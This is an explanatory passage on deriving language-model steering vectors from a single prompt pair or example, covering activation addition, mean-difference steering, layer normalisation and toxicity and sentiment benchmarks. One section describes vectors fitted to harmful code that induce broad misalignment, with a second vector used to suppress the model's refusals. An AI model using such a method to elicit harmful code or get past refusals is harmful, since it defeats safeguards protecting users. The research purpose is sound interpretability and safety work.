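# Deriving steering vectors from a single prompt pair or one example

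## Activations, steering vectors and what counts as one example

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to make the text more cheerful, for example, or more likely to refuse a request, or more about weddings. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Researchers usually obtain the vector by averaging over dozens or hundreds of examples of the desired behaviour. They can also derive one from a single pair of short prompts, or by fitting the numbers to a single example, with results that range from very effective to useless.

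Arithmetic of this kind is older than large language models. In the word embeddings of the 2010s (vectors that stand for words), "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", and researchers made faces from image generators smile by moving them along a "smile" direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tried a very simple version on a language model in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the model's internal state for the prompt "Hate" from its state for "Love", then added the difference while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The steered model produced a declaration of love, whereas the unmodified model had produced an insult.

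### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Turner and colleagues did much of their work, represents the sentence "I love dogs" as four tokens: a marker that opens the text, then "I", "love" and "dogs". A lookup table replaces each token's number with a vector, its embedding, which is 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, another model common in this literature.

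These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the vector at "dogs" comes to carry information about "love". The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at "dogs" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it, and repeats the process. From here on, "activation" means the vector at one token position at one layer, such as the vector at "dogs" at layer 6.

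What matters for steering is how the layers pass on their results. A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and define it as the original embedding plus the output of all the previous layers. Writing e for the embedding of "dogs" and o₁, o₂ and so on for what each layer contributes at that position, the activation after layer l is

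h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₗ

Every later layer takes its input from this total and adds its own output to it. The stream itself does no processing, and each layer's output stays there until a later layer cancels it.

A vector that an experimenter inserts partway through the model is added to the sum just as a layer's own output is. The later layers take it as part of their input, and unless one of them removes it, it is still in the sum when the model computes its prediction. This explains why an insertion can have an effect, but not why the effect should be sensible. Turner and colleagues remark that in most programs, adding values to loosely chosen places in memory would produce nothing useful.

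### The steering rule

Nearly all the methods in this field apply the vector in the same way:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the model's activation without steering, v is the steering vector (a list of numbers the same length as h), c is the coefficient, a single number, and h′ is the activation that the rest of the model receives instead of h. The experimenter has to choose c, the layer at which to add cv (the injection layer), and the token positions to add it to.

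Turner and colleagues explain the rule with a simplified example in which each activation is one number instead of 1,600. Just before layer 6, the four positions of "I love dogs" hold −10, 20, 35 and 5. If the "wedding" vector is 36 and is added only at the position of "I", the 20 there becomes 56 with c = 1, 92 with c = 2, and −16 with c = −1, which is a push away from weddings. The value at "dogs" is still 5 at that point, but the addition affects it in later layers because attention carries information from "I" to the positions after it.

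Doubling the vector v and halving the coefficient c changes nothing, so coefficients from different papers can't be compared without knowing the lengths of the vectors. Turner and colleagues typically use coefficients below 15. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, get their effects with multipliers of 1 or 2, positive or negative, and find that larger ones degrade the text. Turner and colleagues add their vector near the front of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt ends. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also distinguishes the position where a vector is added from the position where it was extracted.

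### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed v to many different activations makes sense only if the property to be steered lies in roughly the same direction in all of them. The assumption that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the wording that made it popular, neural networks represent features of their input, from grammatical gender to honesty, as directions in activation space.

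*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) distinguishes several properties of directions that people tend to conflate. A direction may be universal, meaning that it is the same in every context; scalable, meaning that moving further along it strengthens the feature; or disentangled, meaning that moving along it leaves other features unchanged. Steering benefits from all three. Scalability lets the coefficient control the feature's strength, and disentanglement keeps unrelated behaviour unchanged. Steering from one example depends most on universality. If the direction for "loving" varies from sentence to sentence, an average over many sentences may still recover what those directions have in common, but a vector from one sentence captures only that sentence's direction.

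There is decent evidence that some features are represented as directions in a model's activations. Much of it comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones in its activations were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model didn't represent the stones linearly. But the same kind of probe reached 99 per cent when trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, so the model did have a direction for the stones, based on whose they were rather than on colour, the feature the experimenters had first thought of.

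A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it. Turner and colleagues argue that steering is stronger evidence, since adding the direction changes what the model writes, at least on the prompts they examined.

Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Its strong form, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie along a spiral. Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for today's type of language model. The weak form, that some features are linear, is compatible with these counterexamples, but it is hard to refute because any nonlinear feature can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group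 Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. The theoretical results that predict linear structure also apply to the last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

Lee and colleagues say that every such claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. This is a sound rule for steering too. If a "Love" minus "Hate" vector works at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, that is evidence about that feature at that layer of that model, but almost no evidence about honesty in a newer model.

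### The usual method: averaging over many pairs

The standard of comparison for any one-example vector is the mean-difference vector, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced for steering the Llama 2 chat models under the name contrastive activation addition. It starts from contrast pairs, two prompts meant to differ only in the property of interest. Braun gives an example for short-sightedness. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, labels the choices A and B, and comes in two copies, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The experimenter runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer letter at a chosen layer, and subtracts the second from the first. Then the same again for the next question, and at the end an average:

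v = (1/N) · Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

N is the number of pairs, pᵢ is the i-th question, cᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, cᵢ⁻ is the answer that does not, and a(…) is the recorded activation.

Averaging helps because the difference for any one pair contains more than the behaviour. If the impatient answer happens to be B, the subtraction also picks up the difference between the letters B and A. This difference is not small, since Panickssery and colleagues note that activations in this format always separate by letter. If the impatient answer is A in half the dataset and B in the other half, averaging cancels the letter parts, but they remain in the difference from a single pair. More generally, if the unwanted parts vary independently from pair to pair, averaging over N pairs shrinks them by a factor of the square root of N. Braun settled on 250 pairs after checking when the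 vectors stopped changing, which would shrink the unwanted parts by a factor of about 16.

Adding more pairs does not reduce faults that all the pairs share. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), these faults commonly arise when the positive and negative prompts differ in length, syntax, answer format or task framing, so the vector encodes that difference along with the concept or instead of it.

The definition has been stable. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (November 2026) still uses it, with whole free-text responses in place of single letters. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes averaged vectors as more robust than those from one pair, but they can still be unreliable. Braun's thesis examines their failures. They have little effect on some behaviours, and on some inputs they push the model in the wrong direction. When a one-example vector fails, it is therefore worth checking first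 whether the averaged one would have worked.

### Three things people mean by "one example"

With N = 1, the formula above reduces to a single subtraction. This is the simplest meaning of steering from one example, where the example is one contrast pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". The pair contains two prompts, and Turner and colleagues, who call the method activation addition, say it needs as few as two samples. It involves no training, only a run of the model on each prompt. The person choosing the pair decides both what to steer towards and what to steer away from.

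Some concepts, such as weddings, have no obvious opposite, so researchers compare one prompt with a neutral baseline instead. For their wedding vector, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), a study of whether models can detect concepts inserted into their activations, builds each vector by comparing a single noun, such as "Dust" or "Trumpets", with a large set of baseline words. In this case, "one example" means one example of the target concept. The baseline may contain many words, but the same words can be reused for each new concept.

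In the remaining sense, one example is a single input paired with a target output. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) used a request for a Python web server, with the beginning of the code already filled in, as the input and a harmful snippet of code as the target. He then adjusted a vector by gradient descent, which changes its numbers in small steps, each chosen to bring the model's output closer to the target. This method does not use subtraction or require a second prompt. The example specifies what the model should write, and the optimiser can find any direction that produces that output, including one that comparing prompts would not have found. Turner and colleagues also distinguish methods that compute a vector from methods that search for one.

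The count of one deserves some suspicion in all these cases, because a vector can come from one example while the decision to use it, at a given layer and strength, depends on many more. Dunefsky's harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so he also steered with a second vector, fitted to a separate request, to suppress the refusals. Turner and colleagues tried various contrast pairs before finding good ones, and searched over layers and coefficients, usually layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20.

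### Why anyone wants to use so little data

The reason given most often is speed, which is a fair one when the alternative is fine-tuning (further training of the model's own weights). Computing a vector by subtraction needs no backward passes, the more compute-intensive part of training, so any machine that can run the model can do it. Turner and colleagues found most of their contrast pairs within minutes, and working that quickly makes it easy to test many ideas.

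Deriving a vector from a single pair takes only slightly less computation than averaging over many pairs. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector from a full dataset, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Using one pair cuts the five minutes to a few seconds, which is helpful but hardly decisive. Fitting a vector by gradient descent, even to one example, also requires backward passes, which averaging does not.

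Obtaining the examples is the larger burden. Panickssery and colleagues could take most of their questions from existing collections, but had to generate new ones with GPT-4 for hallucination and refusal. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes building contrastive pairs as simple in practice, but also calls depending on them an inherent limitation of existing methods. Both can be true, because the difficulty depends on the behaviour. Pairs are easy to write for sentiment or flattery, but hard to write for a behaviour that someone has seen a model show only once or twice, or that nobody can describe well enough to produce variations on. A method that works from one example would matter most for these harder cases.

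Dunefsky has a more theoretical motive. If one example is enough to find a direction that governs harmful behaviour in general, then the model's representation of that behaviour is easy to locate, and people trying to suppress it would not have to find each variety separately. His own results support this only in part. He fitted vectors to four different pieces of harmful code, and all four made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. However, the cosine similarities between them were only 0.217 to 0.374 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Those values are far above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions, but far below what one would expect if the vectors were four estimates of a single direction.

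## Computing a vector by subtracting two prompts

In one example of activation addition, Turner and colleagues subtract GPT-2-XL's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love", both taken just before layer 6. They multiply the difference by 5 and add it to the activations at the first few positions of the user's prompt. The model then runs as usual from layer 6 onwards.

The procedure fits into one expression. Write f(x) for the activations that reach the injection layer when the model processes a prompt x, and g for everything the model does from that layer on. The unsteered output is g(f(x)), and the steered output is

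g( f(x) + c · [f(p₊) − f(p₋)] )

where p₊ is the prompt to steer towards, p₋ is the prompt to steer away from, and c is the coefficient. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so the experimenter computes it once and can reuse it. Nothing in the model's training involved adding three separate runs together, and Turner and colleagues write that they were surprised it worked.

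In this expression, f(x) is a sequence of vectors, one for each token. The three prompts usually differ in length, so much of the method's practical detail concerns how to align their sequences.

### Making the two prompts the same length

GPT-2's tokeniser keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate". Counting the marker that opens every text, the first prompt has two tokens and the second has three. The third position would therefore have an "ate" activation to subtract but no "Love" activation to subtract it from, so a coefficient of 5 would subtract five times the "ate" activation from the user's prompt. Padding the shorter prompt on the right with spaces until the token counts match avoids this, and Turner and colleagues report that it gives good results.

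The activation at the space after "Love" still contains traces of "Love", though, because of attention. Attention in these models never carries information backward, so the activation at "H" contains nothing about the "ate" that follows. The subtraction therefore gives zero at the opening marker (for a reason explained below), "Love" minus "H" at the next position, and a space minus "ate" at the last. Only the last position involves hate. A pair's name describes the contrast the experimenter had in mind, which matches the arithmetic only loosely. "Anger" minus "Calm", another pair from the same work, is computed as "Ang" minus "Cal" followed by "er" minus "m".

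GPT-2's tokens often include the space before a word, so " weddings" is one token, while "Weddings" without the space splits into "W", "edd" and "ings". Turner and colleagues include the leading space, which keeps the concept in one position instead of three. For a neutral p₋, they find that repeated spaces work best and that the end-of-text token works notably worse.

### The example with one number per activation

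With the lengths equal, the experimenter runs the model on both prompts, stores the activations at every position just before the injection layer, and subtracts position by position. If i counts positions from 0, the opening marker, the steering sequence and the steered activations are

Δᵢ = hᵢ(p₊) − hᵢ(p₋)

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c · Δᵢ

for as many positions as the padded pair has. Later positions keep their own values at that layer. This version lines up the start of the pair with the start of the user's prompt. The algorithm allows other alignments, but Turner and colleagues use this one throughout their paper.

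In the simplified "I love dogs" example, the model's run on " wedding", with no second prompt, gives a value for the opening marker too: −10, alongside the 36 for the word. With a coefficient of 1, the full sum looks like this:

| | Opening marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| " wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Steered | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

Attention carries the change at "I" to later positions. In this invented example, the value at "dogs" is 15 instead of 12 by the end of the model.

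The opening marker has also gone from −10 to −20, a change unrelated to weddings. Subtracting a second prompt prevents this. The marker comes first in every text and has no earlier token to take information from, so its activation is always −10. Suppose a blank space gives −10 and 6 (the 6 is made up for this illustration). Subtracting these from the values for " wedding" leaves 0 and 30. With this vector added, the value at "I" becomes 50 and the marker stays at −10. The difference between the two versions grows with the coefficient. At c = 5, the single prompt would move the marker to −60, while the pair would still leave it at −10.

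The same reasoning applies to any words that both prompts start with. One of Turner and colleagues' pairs is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". They differ only in the last word, so every entry in the steering sequence is zero except the last. When the team added this sequence to "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to", the only nonzero entry lined up with the comma.

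Other pairs don't line up word for word. The method subtracts activations position by position, so in "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", the first words cancel, and then "do" is subtracted from "talk", "not" from "about" and "talk" from "weddings". This can still produce a useful vector, presumably because by layer 20, where the team used this pair, the activation at each position holds a lot of information about the sentence so far as well as about its own word.

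### What the subtraction is meant to cancel

Besides the word's meaning, the activation for "Love" reflects its position at the start of the text, its capital letter, and whatever the model adds to nearly every activation regardless of content. If s is everything other than the meaning, the activations for the two words can be written as s + u and s + w. Adding five times the "Love" activation alone would add 5s along with 5u, even though the activations for the user's prompt already contain something like s. Subtracting the other word's activation first cancels s, so only 5(u − w) is added.

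The negative prompt also determines which aspect of the positive prompt the vector keeps. "Love" and "Hate" both concern strong feelings towards someone. If the model represents this shared feature as a direction, subtracting "Hate" from "Love" removes it and leaves their difference. Subtracting a blank space instead keeps the strong feeling in the vector. Turner and colleagues found "Love" alone less effective than the pair, and describe the second prompt as a way to implicitly specify the desired direction.

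This account assumes that s is the same in both prompts, but the tokenisation of "Hate" shows that it need not be. A capitalised whole word and a single capital letter are different kinds of token, and a single subtraction cannot separate that difference from the emotional one.

At layer 0, adding a prompt's embeddings to blank positions with a coefficient of 1 is the same as typing the prompt. At later layers, the steering vector still includes the difference between the embeddings for "Anger" and "Calm", because the residual stream is a sum that starts from the embedding. Perhaps activation addition only inserts an extra word into the prompt at those layers too. If so, there would be little reason to run the model as far as layer 6 or layer 20, since the token embeddings are available without running it.

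Turner and colleagues recorded the "Anger" minus "Calm" difference at different depths and added it before layer 20 each time. The difference in raw embeddings had little or no effect on how angry the completions were. The difference recorded before layer 2 made some completions angrier and others friendly, and the one recorded before layer 20 worked best. The layer-2 vector still seemed less effective when the team stretched it by a factor of about 2.9 to match the length of the layer-20 vector, so the much shorter length of early activations does not seem to explain the result by itself. The layers in between evidently add something to the difference that makes it useful for steering. The team judged this by reading sampled completions for one prompt pair, which is weak evidence of how much each layer contributes.

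### One vector per token, or one for every position

A contrast pair yields a short sequence of vectors. The pair "Love" and "Hate" yields three vectors of 1,600 numbers each, the first of which is all zeros. Mean-difference steering instead uses the same vector at every position after the user's prompt.

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on IBM's open-source library of steering methods, describes another difference, in timing. Activation addition changes the activations only during the initial forward pass, the model's first run from input to prediction, which processes the whole prompt at once. With a mean-difference vector, the experimenter adds the vector again at each generated token. The one-off addition still influences later text because models normally store intermediate results for the prompt and reuse them in the further pass that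 each new token takes, and all the layers above the injection point computed their results from steered activations. Its influence will probably weaken over a long text as unsteered tokens accumulate, whereas that of the repeated addition should hold up better.

The choice between a sequence of vectors and a single vector depends partly on the amount of data. A sequence taken from one pair can preserve the position of each word. Across hundreds of pairs with different wording, the third token of one prompt has no particular relation to the third token of another, so it makes more sense to record activations at one comparable position in each pair, such as the answer letter, and average across pairs.

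*PIXEL* (2025) still uses position-specific steering. It sets a separate strength for each position, using a formula for the smallest change that brings the activation there to a target alignment with the desired attribute. Like activation addition, it steers by position, but it needs more data because it learns the attribute's directions from a set of examples.

### Layer normalisation and the size of the addition

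A coefficient of 10 sounds large, and in one sense it is enormous. To see how much of the prompt survives it, one needs a detail of the model that the account of the residual stream left out. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer take a rescaled copy of the stream as input, not the stream itself. Vu and Nguyen, in *Angular Steering*, write the two steps of a layer in this form:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

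h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

(The attention step also uses the normalised activations at earlier positions.) In GPT-2, Norm is layer normalisation. It subtracts the average of the numbers in the activation from each of them and divides by their standard deviation:

Norm(h) = (h − mean(h)) / sd(h)

Before the learned scale and shift, the normalized activation always has the same length, the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 40 for GPT-2-XL's 1,600. Doubling every number in h doesn't change Norm(h). The later layers therefore depend on the proportion of steering vector to original activation, and adding a large vector reduces the original activation's contribution.

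Turner and colleagues compared the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector with that of the prompt's own activation at the same position, before layer 20, using the user's prompt "I think you're". With a coefficient of 1, the two were about equally long. To get angry completions, they used a coefficient of 10, which made the steering vector about ten times as long as the activation. As a rule of thumb, steering content then makes up 10/11, or about 90 per cent, of the later layers' input at that position.

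The 10/11 figure is correct only if the two vectors point the same way, because only then do their lengths add. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, the prompt's content enters the next layer at 1/√(1 + 10²) of its usual strength, or just under a tenth. This is close to the 1/11 left for the prompt in the first calculation.

Turner and colleagues call the proportion surprising, given that the model still writes coherent text. The positions where the vector is added explain some of this coherence. "Anger" and "Calm" have two tokens each, so the addition changes the activations at "I" and "think" but not at "you" and "'re". The twenty layers of attention before the addition could also have already carried the relevant information from "I think" to those last two tokens.

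Normalisation also gives increases in the coefficient diminishing returns. By the same rule of thumb, raising the coefficient from 1 to 10 takes the steering share from 1/2 to 10/11, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds only about four percentage points. Large coefficients can still ruin the text, and how large they must be to do so differs greatly between vectors.

Normalisation applies only to the copy of the stream that each layer takes as input. The oversized sum therefore stays in the stream, and the ordinary-sized outputs of later layers change it little. Vu and Nguyen argue that an intervention should preserve the activation's length, and their own method rotates the activation towards the desired direction instead of adding to it. The experimenter sets the proportion directly by choosing the angle.

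### Where in the prompt to add it

The steering sequence is usually shorter than the user's prompt, so it can be aligned with the front, middle or end of the prompt. The team that introduced activation addition compared all three placements on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". They used the pair " wedding" minus a space, added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 1. Across 100 completions per placement, the average number of wedding-related words per completion was 0.70 at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end.

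The team thinks later placement steers more strongly, but the numbers are weak evidence for this. If the counts vary as independent rare events do, each average has a standard error of around 0.09, so the gap of 0.17 between front and end is less than one and a half standard errors. Wedding words also tend to come in clusters, which makes the true uncertainty larger, and the test used only one prompt and one vector.

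The evidence is stronger for the other finding, that additions at the front and in the middle left the text coherent, while additions at the end tended to break the grammar where the completion joins the prompt. The model's predictions at "said", the last token, show why. With the " wedding" vector added there at a coefficient of 4, the five most probable next tokens included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". These words can all follow "wedding" but not "I went up to my friend and said". The addition had carried over the model's predictions for the word after "wedding" as well as the topic.

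At earlier positions this does no harm, because the prompt already supplies the next word and nobody uses the model's predictions there. The final position then receives the addition only through attention, after further layers have processed it. Turner and colleagues suggest that an addition at the last position prevents this processing. For the same reason, they exclude the directly modified positions when they measure how steering changes the model's predictions. That is fair for judging generated text, but their measurements leave out the positions where the disturbance is greatest.

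Mean-difference steering makes the puzzle harder to explain, because it adds a vector at the positions that produce the next token, yet the text stays coherent when the multiplier is small. A plausible explanation is that a vector from one pair of words keeps the expectations attached to those particular words, while averaging over many pairs removes them. If so, adding a single-pair vector at a fixed place at the front is partly a way to cope with those expectations.

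### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

The experimenter still has to find the injection layer and the coefficient by trial. The search mentioned earlier, over layers 6 to 24 of GPT-2-XL's 48, gives 342 possible settings for each pair when combined with whole-number coefficients from 3 to 20, but nobody needs to try them all. Turner and colleagues report that good settings carry over fairly well between vectors for the same model, provided the concepts are about equally abstract. Their "Love" vector works best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories, which they consider more abstract, works better at layer 23. Good coefficients can also fall outside the search range, as the conspiracy vector and the main wedding vector both use a coefficient of 1.

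Miehling and colleagues include activation addition in the IBM library as a set of interchangeable components. One computes the steering sequence from a single prompt pair, another selects the layer, and a third adds the scaled sequence to the activations. The mean-difference method computes its vector differently but uses the same component to add it. The library changes the activations through hooks, which are small functions that run at a chosen point inside the model. Hooks require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only through a web interface generally do not provide.

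Users of the library supply two prompts and can leave the other settings at their defaults. IBM's documentation, *Activation Addition (ActAdd)*, gives a default layer about 20 per cent of the way through the model, which would be layer 9 or 10 in GPT-2-XL, and typical coefficients from 1 to 15. By default, the addition starts at token position 1. The library also has two options that were not part of the original algorithm. One sets the vector at each position to length 1 before scaling, and the other keeps the activation at its original length after steering, much as Vu and Nguyen recommend.

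The documentation also contains a small rerun on GPT-2-XL in which the placement problem easily recurs. IBM applies the pair about constantly discussing weddings, at layer 20 with a coefficient of 4, to four short prompts. One of these, "I hate you because", has four tokens. The longer prompt of the pair has at least seven, so a sequence added near the front reaches the last token, "because". The completion starts "about the same time, I was on a plane", which doesn't follow grammatically from the prompt and has nothing to do with weddings. Adding at the front avoids the last token only if the user's prompt is longer than the pair.

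## What single-pair vectors have been shown to do

The original work on activation addition uses a wedding vector as its running example. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They added the difference to GPT-2-XL's activations, with a coefficient of 1, as the model continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". For each injection layer, they sampled 200 completions of 40 tokens and counted a completion as about weddings if it contained any of nine words, such as "bride", "married" and "honeymoon". Steering at the best layer raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The vector had some effect at the first layer, and the effect grew until layer 6 and then declined.

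This figure is a best case because the team chose the prompt to give GPT-2-XL an opportunity to bring up weddings, and the figure is for the best of 48 layers. In the placement test described earlier, the singular " wedding", added at the front at layer 6 with the same coefficient, produced an average of 0.70 wedding words per completion, so at most 70 of those 100 completions can have contained one. The plural may steer better than the singular, or the two tests may have differed in some other setting.

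The vector also changes the model's predictions for text the model did not write. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on 500 web documents (about 500,000 tokens), with and without the vector added, this time at layer 16, and compared the probabilities of the words that actually came next. "Bride" became about five times as probable on average and "wedding" nearly three times. Most of the other large increases were for related words such as "married" and "dress", but the tokens "OG" and "08" also became at least twice as probable. The team suspects that GPT-2-XL represents these tokens in directions that overlap with wedding-related ones. Decreases were much smaller, and the largest was about 30 per cent, for "Image".

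### Other topics

Turner and colleagues also steered toward a range of other topics, each given by a single token, using the more neutral prompt "Did you know that". They generated 100 steered completions per topic, asked GPT-3.5 whether each was related to the topic, and compared the share judged related with the share for unsteered completions. Steering raised the share by 5 to 20 percentage points for most topics, but did not raise it for "art".

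The smaller gains could be due to chance. If about one completion in ten is relevant, the difference between two sets of 100 completions has a standard error of about four points. In a later version of the experiment, Turner and colleagues generated 1,000 completions per topic and had GPT-4o-mini judge them, which reduces that error to just over one point. Relevance rose by 5 to 25 points on every topic with a coefficient of 2.

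Those gains are far below the wedding result. The prompt was less likely to lead to the topic, and a judge decided whether the whole text was related to it, whereas the wedding test searched for any of nine words. A gain of 5 to 25 points is probably the better guide for someone steering towards a new topic without tuning the layer for it.

### How the team picked its examples

Most of the pairs that made the method known have no such counts. The evidence that "Anger" minus "Calm" makes GPT-2-XL's output abusive, or that a pair about the Eiffel Tower makes the output place the tower in Rome, consists of completions that the team read and selected.

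Turner and colleagues report that they generated three completions with steering and three without for each prompt pair, then printed the most compelling pair of steered and unsteered completions. This selection makes a vector look more reliable than it is. If steering works on 40 per cent of completions, at least one of three will show the effect 78 per cent of the time. With the Eiffel Tower pair, the printed completion sends visitors to the Vatican, but the other two send them to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans. The team chose the paper's opening example, a declaration of love, from 30 completions because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity.

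The team thought that twelve pairs each demonstrated a distinct ability of the method. It kept eleven and left one out because that pair's first three completions were unusually unimpressive. Eleven out of twelve is not a success rate, because the team had revised its pairs to make them work, and the twelve exclude those that never did.

The choices of sampling settings and random seeds are less open to suspicion. The team fixed its sampling settings before the experiments began. It later thought these settings were unusual, so it asked an outside researcher who didn't know them to find good settings for the unmodified model. All the demonstrations still worked with the researcher's settings, and the team thought the results looked better. The demonstrations also worked with two more random seeds.

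The vectors worked less reliably on Llama-1-13B, where Turner and colleagues tried five of the pairs with the layers and coefficients they had used for GPT-2-XL. "Love" minus "Hate" and "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" worked, but the other three pairs failed. The anger pair produced "a very lucky person", the model still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and a pair meant to stop it talking about injuries produced text about a child being hit on the head with a rock. Some of these failures may come from the settings, since layer 20 of one model need not correspond to layer 20 of another. The wedding results did carry over to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

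### Toxicity and sentiment

Benchmarks avoid most of this selection because one vector has to work on a large random sample of prompts. Turner and colleagues used the pair "Love" and "Hate" for their benchmarks on two Meta models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models to produce abusive language. The Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. Steering lowered OPT's score from 0.134 to 0.112 (about 16 per cent) and Llama 3's from 0.114 to 0.108 (about 5 per cent). The team repeated the sampling five times and reports that both drops are statistically significant, though few readers would notice one as small as Llama 3's. It also reports only a small loss of fluency and relevance.

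The sentiment test used film reviews from the IMDb website. The model had to continue a positive review negatively or a negative review positively, and a classifier decided whether it had succeeded. Turner and colleagues measured disfluency as the perplexity of the continuation under a GPT-3 model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) They measured relevance as the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the review and its continuation. Their results on 1,000 reviews were:

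| Model and method | Positive to negative: success | Disfluency | Relevance | Negative to positive: success | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.430 | 0.445 | 9.38 | 0.423 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.387 | 0.564 | 20.95 | 0.363 |
| OPT, prompted | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.298 | 0.365 | 50.9 | 0.287 |
| OPT, PREADD | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.253 | 0.624 | 67.1 | 0.258 |
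| FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.311 | 0.551 | 22.7 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.437 | 0.417 | 6.09 | 0.426 |
| Llama 3, activation addition | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.354 | 0.669 | 15.2 | 0.275 |

Activation addition clearly changes sentiment in both directions. PREADD does much better from positive to negative, but its text is by far the least fluent in the table. It adjusts the model's next-token predictions by comparing them with and without an added prefix. FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to guide the choice of each token, also beats activation addition from positive to negative on OPT, with about the same fluency.

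Steering roughly doubled or tripled disfluency on OPT, and raised it by half to two and a half times on Llama 3. The highest success rate from negative to positive, 0.669 on Llama 3, came with a fall in relevance from 0.426 to 0.275. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable when the output must contradict the review's mood, but relevance fell much less on OPT for the same task.

The claim that activation addition set a new record in this direction also rests on that 0.669, which is weak evidence because it came from running the method on a newer model than OPT, the model PREADD used. On OPT, activation addition reached only 0.564, against PREADD's 0.624.

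The conditions also differed. Turner and colleagues took some of the rival figures from the PREADD paper, which sampled from all possible next tokens. Their own runs sampled only from the most probable ones, which tends to make text more predictable and so lowers its measured disfluency. The two papers also scored fluency with different versions of GPT-3. Combining their figures can be misleading. In the prompted row, for example, asking OPT for a positive continuation appears to make one less likely (0.365, against 0.445 for the unsteered model). This is probably because the two numbers come from different papers, since Turner and colleagues found a much higher unsteered rate than the PREADD paper had.

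### Why the state-of-the-art claim disappeared

The October 2024 abstract that accompanies these results claims state-of-the-art performance on detoxification and on turning negative text positive. The abstract of a later version says that the method "does not achieve SOTA". That version can be dated as later because it links to a code archive, *Activation Additions* (2024), published on 18 November 2024, and its discussion says that the method had initially seemed to reach the state of the art.

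Between the two versions, Turner and colleagues changed the test. They compared the methods on a common 8-billion-parameter Llama model (Llama 3.1 according to the text, Llama 3 according to one table) and sampled from the full range of next tokens. They also replaced the sentiment classifier, doubled the number of toxicity prompts to 2,000, and added a second toxicity dataset from /pol/, a message board notorious for abuse. In the new results, lower toxicity and higher sentiment success are better, and disfluency is in brackets:

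| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Success, positive to negative | Success, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 (16.0) | 0.323 (19.3) | 0.207 (17.2) | 0.200 (18.5) |
| Activation addition | 0.101 (20.4) | 0.305 (48.0) | 0.395 (29.2) | 0.349 (29.3) |
| Prompted | not tested | not tested | 0.265 (17.9) | 0.246 (18.4) |
| FUDGE | 0.103 (16.2) | 0.269 (20.5) | 0.367 (17.9) | 0.302 (19.8) |
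| PREADD | 0.099 (16.7) | 0.234 (19.3) | 0.420 (19.3) | 0.339 (19.1) |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 (16.1) | 0.205 (18.7) | 0.471 (17.0) | 0.459 (17.5) |

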